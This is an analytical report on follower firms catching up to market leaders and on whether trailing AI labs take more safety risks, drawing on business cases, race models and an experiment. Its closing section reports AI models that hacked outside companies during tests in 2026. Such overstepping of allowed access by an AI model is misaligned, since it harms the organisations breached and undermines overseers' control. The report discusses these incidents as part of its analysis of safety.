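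In the fourth quarter of its 2015 fiscal year, Microsoft wrote off $7.5 billion on the Nokia phone business, slightly more than the announced purchase price, and recorded another $780 million in restructuring costs (Microsoft, 2015). It also cut 7,800 jobs, mostly in phones, according to eWeek's *$7.5 Billion Nokia Write-Down Slashes Microsoft’s Q4 Earnings* (2015). After its early years, Windows Phone never reached 4% of worldwide smartphone sales in any quarter, and by 2016 it had less than 1%.

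Steve Ballmer negotiated Microsoft's purchase of Nokia's phone business as chief executive, and his successor, Satya Nadella, wrote it off. Escalation of commitment would predict this. However, Nadella wrote in his memoir that he had opposed the purchase before he got the job, so the two men may just have disagreed about its chances of success.

When Google launched its social network, Google+, in June 2011, Facebook had about 750 million users, but Google could already reach hundreds of millions of people through Gmail, Search and YouTube. It promoted Google+ in all of these products and for a time required a Google+ account to comment on YouTube videos. In October 2013 Google claimed 540 million monthly users, including people who used Google+ features elsewhere on Google.

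The number overstated how much people used the network itself. In October 2018 Google said that 90% of Google+ sessions lasted less than five seconds. It also disclosed a security flaw that might have exposed data from up to 500,000 accounts, and it closed the consumer service in April 2019. Facebook's users had roughly tripled in the meantime. People went where their friends were, and Google could not bring those friends over by creating accounts. Google has not published what the campaign cost.

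### Azure and Google Cloud against Amazon

Amazon started renting out storage and computing power in 2006. Microsoft announced Azure in 2008 and opened it to paying customers in 2010. At first, customers had to write programs specially for Azure. Microsoft later added the kind of plain rented machines that had made Amazon's service popular, and it could sell them to companies that already bought Windows and Office.

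Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025, almost two-thirds of the roughly $116 billion that Amazon's cloud business took in over the same period. Microsoft didn't report Azure's revenue in the early years, so we don't know exactly how far behind it started. Microsoft has also never said how much the campaign cost.

Google had less experience selling to companies and lost more time. Its cloud division, which also sells office software, had an operating loss of $5.6 billion in 2020 and made its first quarterly profit in early 2023. It is now very profitable but still in third place.

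Amazon, the leader in cloud computing, increased its cloud revenue from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $107.6 billion in 2024. A follower in that market could build a very large business while Amazon kept growing.

### What the successful campaigns had in common

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable as more people use it. In the table, the term has a looser meaning that also covers Google's extra search data and the apps that popular phones attracted.

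| Campaign | Follower's control of distribution | Network effect in the leader's favour | Market growth | Value of second place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | Strong, through Windows | Still forming | Fast | None directly, but it protected Windows | Overtook Netscape |
| Bing | Strong only on Windows | Strong | Fast, mainly on phones | Modest | Remained far behind |
| Windows Phone | Weak | Strong | Fast | Negative | Microsoft gave up |
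| Google+ | Strong | Very strong | Fast | Very little | Google closed it |
| Azure | Fairly strong among companies | Weak | Fast | High | Large second place |
| Google Cloud | Weak | Weak | Fast | High, even in third place | Profitable |

Network effects match the results best. In all three failures, the leader had a strong network effect. One was forming in browsers, because developers had begun to treat Navigator as a platform, but Microsoft caught up before many of them depended on it. In cloud computing, a customer gains little when other companies use the same provider.

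Distribution mattered, but it did not guarantee success. Google+ failed despite excellent distribution, while Google Cloud succeeded without much of it. Market growth doesn't distinguish the campaigns that succeeded from those that failed. Smartphone sales roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2014, and Microsoft still failed to catch up. Growth helped followers only when new customers had no strong reason to choose the leader.

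Six cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. Even if they were a random sample, three successes in six would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. One of the four conditions could also match the results by luck. If each condition held for three cases picked at random, there would be a 19% chance that at least one condition held for exactly the three successes. The cases are also not a random sample, since they are all famous and four come from one company. They can support only the narrower conclusion that heavy spending by a rich follower does not guarantee success and that being years behind does not rule it out.

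### Which conditions hold for AI models

The market for AI is growing even faster than the cloud market did, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales show that a company in second place can earn a lot of revenue. It can do so without making a profit, though, and customers who can download a good open-weight model will not pay much for one that is only slightly better.

Network effects are harder to judge. Selling models to companies looks much like selling cloud services. A company can send some of its work to Claude and some to Gemini, and can usually change the mix without asking its own customers to do anything. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue even though far more people used ChatGPT than Claude, which suggests that OpenAI's larger user base did not give it a decisive advantage.

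Consumer chatbots look more like search. ChatGPT still had most of the world's chatbot traffic more than three years after its release. People get used to one assistant, and they may be less willing to leave once it remembers their earlier conversations.

It is uncertain whether popular chatbots gain from their users' data, as Google's search engine did. In its 2024 ruling, the court found that Google had built the language models LaMDA, PaLM and PaLM 2 without user data, but it relied on a Google executive's testimony, and those models are now old. Developers can also learn from what happens after a model answers, such as whether a programmer keeps the code it wrote, and a lab with more users can collect more of this data. Nadella told the court that AI could worsen the "vicious cycle" that had trapped Bing (Barakat and Liedtke, 2024, *Court rules Google's search engine dominance is antitrust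 violation and illegal*).

Google sells models to companies and to the public, so it can do well in one market even if it does badly in the other. Meta depends much more on the public. It can promote Muse in its own apps, but Google+ had similar help and still failed. Unlike a social network, an assistant is useful even if the user's friends don't use it, so Bing is probably the closer parallel. It was comparable to Google's search engine and had good distribution, but people already used Google out of habit.

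If Muse did end up like Bing, the cost would be much harder for Meta to bear than it was for Microsoft. At its 2026 rate, Meta invests $100 billion in less than nine months, about as much as Microsoft put into search in two decades, before adjusting for inflation. Microsoft's online losses in fiscal 2010 and 2011 were about a tenth of its operating profit, so it could sustain them for years. Meta would need lenders or new shareholders to keep investing at this pace for as long as Microsoft did, unless it could rent out many of its data centres.

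## What catch-up campaigns do to safety

Microsoft's failure to catch up in phones hurt its shareholders and staff. An AI lab that hurries to catch up could also harm people outside the company, such as by releasing a model before testing it properly. Leading labs hurry too, so the question is whether being behind gives a lab more reason to take risks.

### Who has more to lose from an accident

Suppose the prize is worth 100, and that with careful development the leader has a 70% chance of winning it and the follower has a 20% chance. Rushing would add ten percentage points to either lab's chance, but it might also cause an accident that ruins the lab. The leader would risk an expected prize of 80 to gain 10, so it should rush only if the chance of an accident is below 12.5%. The follower would risk only 30 for the same gain, so it should rush if the chance of an accident is below about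 33%.

A follower with a large existing business has more to lose from an accident. If an accident would also destroy a business worth 200, the follower's limit falls to about 4%, well below the leader's. But a rival's win may also endanger that business, which would raise the limit again.

| Lab | Value if careful | Value if it rushes without an accident | Highest acceptable chance of an accident |
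|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, no other business | 70 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Follower, no other business | 20 | 30 | 33% |
| Follower with a business worth 200 | 220 | 230 | 4.3% |
| The same follower, if a rival's win would cost that business 100 | 140 | 160 | 12.5% |

xAI in 2023 was close to the second row. Google and Meta belong somewhere in the last two, depending on how much damage they expect from a rival's success. The example counts only harm to the lab itself. Harm to other people affects the decision only if it comes back to the lab through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws.

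A follower that is too far behind has little reason to take risks. If rushing raised its chance of winning from 20% to only 21%, a follower with no other business would accept at most a 5% risk of disaster. The most dangerous follower may therefore be one that still thinks it can win.

### An experiment with pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies in an AI race. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the players split the points if they tied.

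Each Unsafe choice added to a player's risk of losing everything. Choosing Unsafe every time raised that risk to its maximum, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and choosing it half the time raised it to half the maximum.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. They later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups.

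The claim in the title comes from an exploratory analysis run after these predictions had failed. It relates 2,888 decisions to the players' previous moves and to the gap between the players. In one full version, which accounts for each player's first move, each extra step of lead lowers the log odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). If a level player chose Unsafe half the time, a player one step behind would choose it about 57% of the time. Without the first move, the drop is 0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

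Both figures apply only when the two players had just chosen Safe. Adding up the coefficients of the first version gives the effect in the other situations:

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of one more step of lead on the log odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 |
| Only the rival Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Only the player Unsafe | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 |

After their own Unsafe move, players who are behind play slightly safer, if there is any difference at all. In a simpler version that doesn't separate the four situations, players who are behind also play safer, but neither result is significant at the 5% level.

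The results are hard to interpret partly because Unsafe moves put a player in front, so bold players tend to be ahead of cautious ones. The version with the significant result accounts for the first move, which removes part of this problem and is a reason to prefer it. Still, a p-value of 0.048 in one of several exploratory versions is weak evidence, and the paper's title overstates the finding.

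The rules also gave losers a reason to be reckless. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same game, notes that both players build up risk but only a player in first place can suffer from it. In a nine-round race with risk capped at 90%, a player who always chooses Unsafe against a rival who does the same ties for first and has a 90% chance of losing everything, so the average payoff is about 7 points. A player who chooses Safe once against that rival finishes second and keeps 16.6 points for certain. A real lab has no such protection, because its model can cause an accident even if the lab is losing.

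The experiment gives better evidence that people copy their rivals. Players who had just played safely had about 80% higher odds of choosing Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of the game with four simple strategies, and it reproduces the differences between the groups fairly well. Two of the strategies always make the same move and the other two copy the rival's last move, so none depends on whether the player is behind. If labs behave the same way, any lab that cuts corners could lead others to do so, whether it is behind or ahead.

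### Races that can end in catastrophe

Unlike the classic race models, four economic models from 2026 include the danger that the technology itself could cause a catastrophe. In all four, a catastrophe ends every lab's profits, whichever lab caused it. A follower can't protect itself by quitting, so it has less reason to quit than if a catastrophe ruined only the lab responsible.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, when more firms compete, the industry puts a larger share of the same total resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number, firms keep racing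 even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe even if it dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can lower the risk when there are few firms, because each firm can then do more safety work. By this reasoning, xAI's entry in 2023 made the race more dangerous, while a larger budget at an existing lab such as Meta could have raised or lowered the risk. Firms in the model make their choices only once, so it doesn't cover how a lab reacts to falling behind.

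Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race among three identical labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

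The model assumes that the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one rule set the same research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Competition for the prize accounts for an estimated 65% or so of the difference in risk, and most of the rest arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. If the assumed risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, competition accounts for 44%.

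In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. On these assumptions, the race would be considerably safer if a third lab gave up instead of trying to catch up. But all the labs in the model start level, and a lab that is far behind probably puts less pressure on the others than a level one does. The paper lists observable leads among the things that could change its results.

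Gan's formula for the prize can also show whether a follower gains more from speed than a leader. The figures below show how much a lab's expected payoff rises when arriving one month sooner improves its chance of the prize. They assume that its two rivals are level with each other.

| Value of the lab's other business | One year behind | Level | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
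| A third of the prize (Gan's assumption) | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Just over three times the prize | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Being behind does not by itself make a lab more eager to hurry, because the gain from speed also depends on how much else the lab has to lose. A follower with nothing else to lose gains nearly twice as much from speed as a leader that also has nothing else to lose. Under Gan's assumption the two gain equally, and when the business at stake is very large, the follower gains less than the leader.

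Drew Fudenberg, who helped derive ε-preemption in 1983, has returned to races with two new models. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms start level and advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Developing the technology creates the danger, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have already built. A firm wants to continue as long as progress over a short period raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance, over the same period, of a disaster that would end them.

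If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop in time to avoid certain disaster, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the gain from another step. They may still go further than a monopolist would. With one set of illustrative numbers, a monopolist stops when the rate of disaster reaches 0.43 per unit of time, while competitors can continue until 0.80. Both firms may race until disaster strikes if they learn of a stop too slowly, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, whatever the danger. A trailing lab that doubles its budget after a failure could easily give that impression, even if it only wants to catch up.

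Only *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) follows a leader and a follower from an unequal start. Its firms can change speed, pause and resume at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the danger is low, but they can hold back when it is high, and always racing at full speed is then no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

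When the firms hold back, the leader may slow down or pause while the follower goes at full speed until they are level. The follower's speed adds no risk during that time, because the risk depends only on the leader's technology. But the leader will wait only if it expects the follower to hold back after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival who then keeps racing earns 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to make it refuse to wait. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader keeps racing regardless of what the follower does.

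An understanding between firms to hold back is harder to maintain when they can hide their newest models for a while before release, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Secrecy also makes it harder for a leader to pause safely, since it has to judge how close its followers are by their released models, which may be months old.

The assumption that a follower's model adds no danger is doubtful for today's AI, because a model can do harm without being the most capable. Meta was still trailing in August 2026 when one of its models hacked another company during a test.

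### What Google, xAI and Meta did

Google became less cautious soon after ChatGPT appeared. In January 2023 The New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. Google also set up a faster review process for new products. This fits the example of a follower with a large business, whose limit rises once a rival threatens that business. The risks were mostly the kind that had led Google to hold back LaMDA, such as offensive answers, so the Times report is little evidence of how Google would treat a catastrophic danger.

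xAI and Meta have both published rules for dangerous models. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said that it would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level until it had reduced the risk, and that it would stop developing one that reached "critical". xAI published a draft the same month, missed its own deadline in May for a finished version, and released one in August. By then it had already launched Grok 4. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model was that it should be dishonest less than half the time on a particular honesty test, which is an undemanding limit.

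Outside assessors gave both companies low marks. The *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its president has called for a pause in advanced AI development. The Institute also helped to fund the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. SaferAI, another non-profit, rated the companies' risk management that year at 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI.

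These ratings mostly favour the leaders, but they can't show that falling behind made xAI and Meta less careful. Both companies' grades are more than a year old and depend heavily on what companies publish. Anthropic was a follower in 2023 and already emphasised safety more than most of its rivals, so a company's founders and aims may matter more than its place in the race. xAI's gas turbines near Memphis are clearer evidence of a follower taking risks for speed, but the danger there was air pollution rather than unsafe AI.

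In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. A trailing lab that cared only about speed would not have done that. But he mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as capable of restraint.

Not all trailing labs took that view. Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Elon Musk supported him although xAI was behind. An equal slowdown would tend to preserve the leaders' advantage, which might explain Zuckerberg's position but not Musk's. The kind of slowdown in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* would suit a follower much better, because it lets the follower catch up first.

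Later that month Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan estimates that if every lab raised the share of computing it uses for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by racing faster.

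After Meta's hacking incident in August, Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, asked what made Meta think it could control something far more capable, Chan and Ortutay reported. But by then AI models had hacked other companies on at least three occasions, and Meta's incident was only one of them. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. That month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in tests that were set up wrongly.

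Counting incidents does not show that followers are less careful. The leaders' models are better at breaking into computer systems, so the same kind of mistake can do more damage. A lab that runs more tests gives its models more chances to escape, and a lab that rarely checks what happened may have no incidents to report. A fair comparison would need to account for how many tests each lab ran, how capable the models were and how closely they were monitored.
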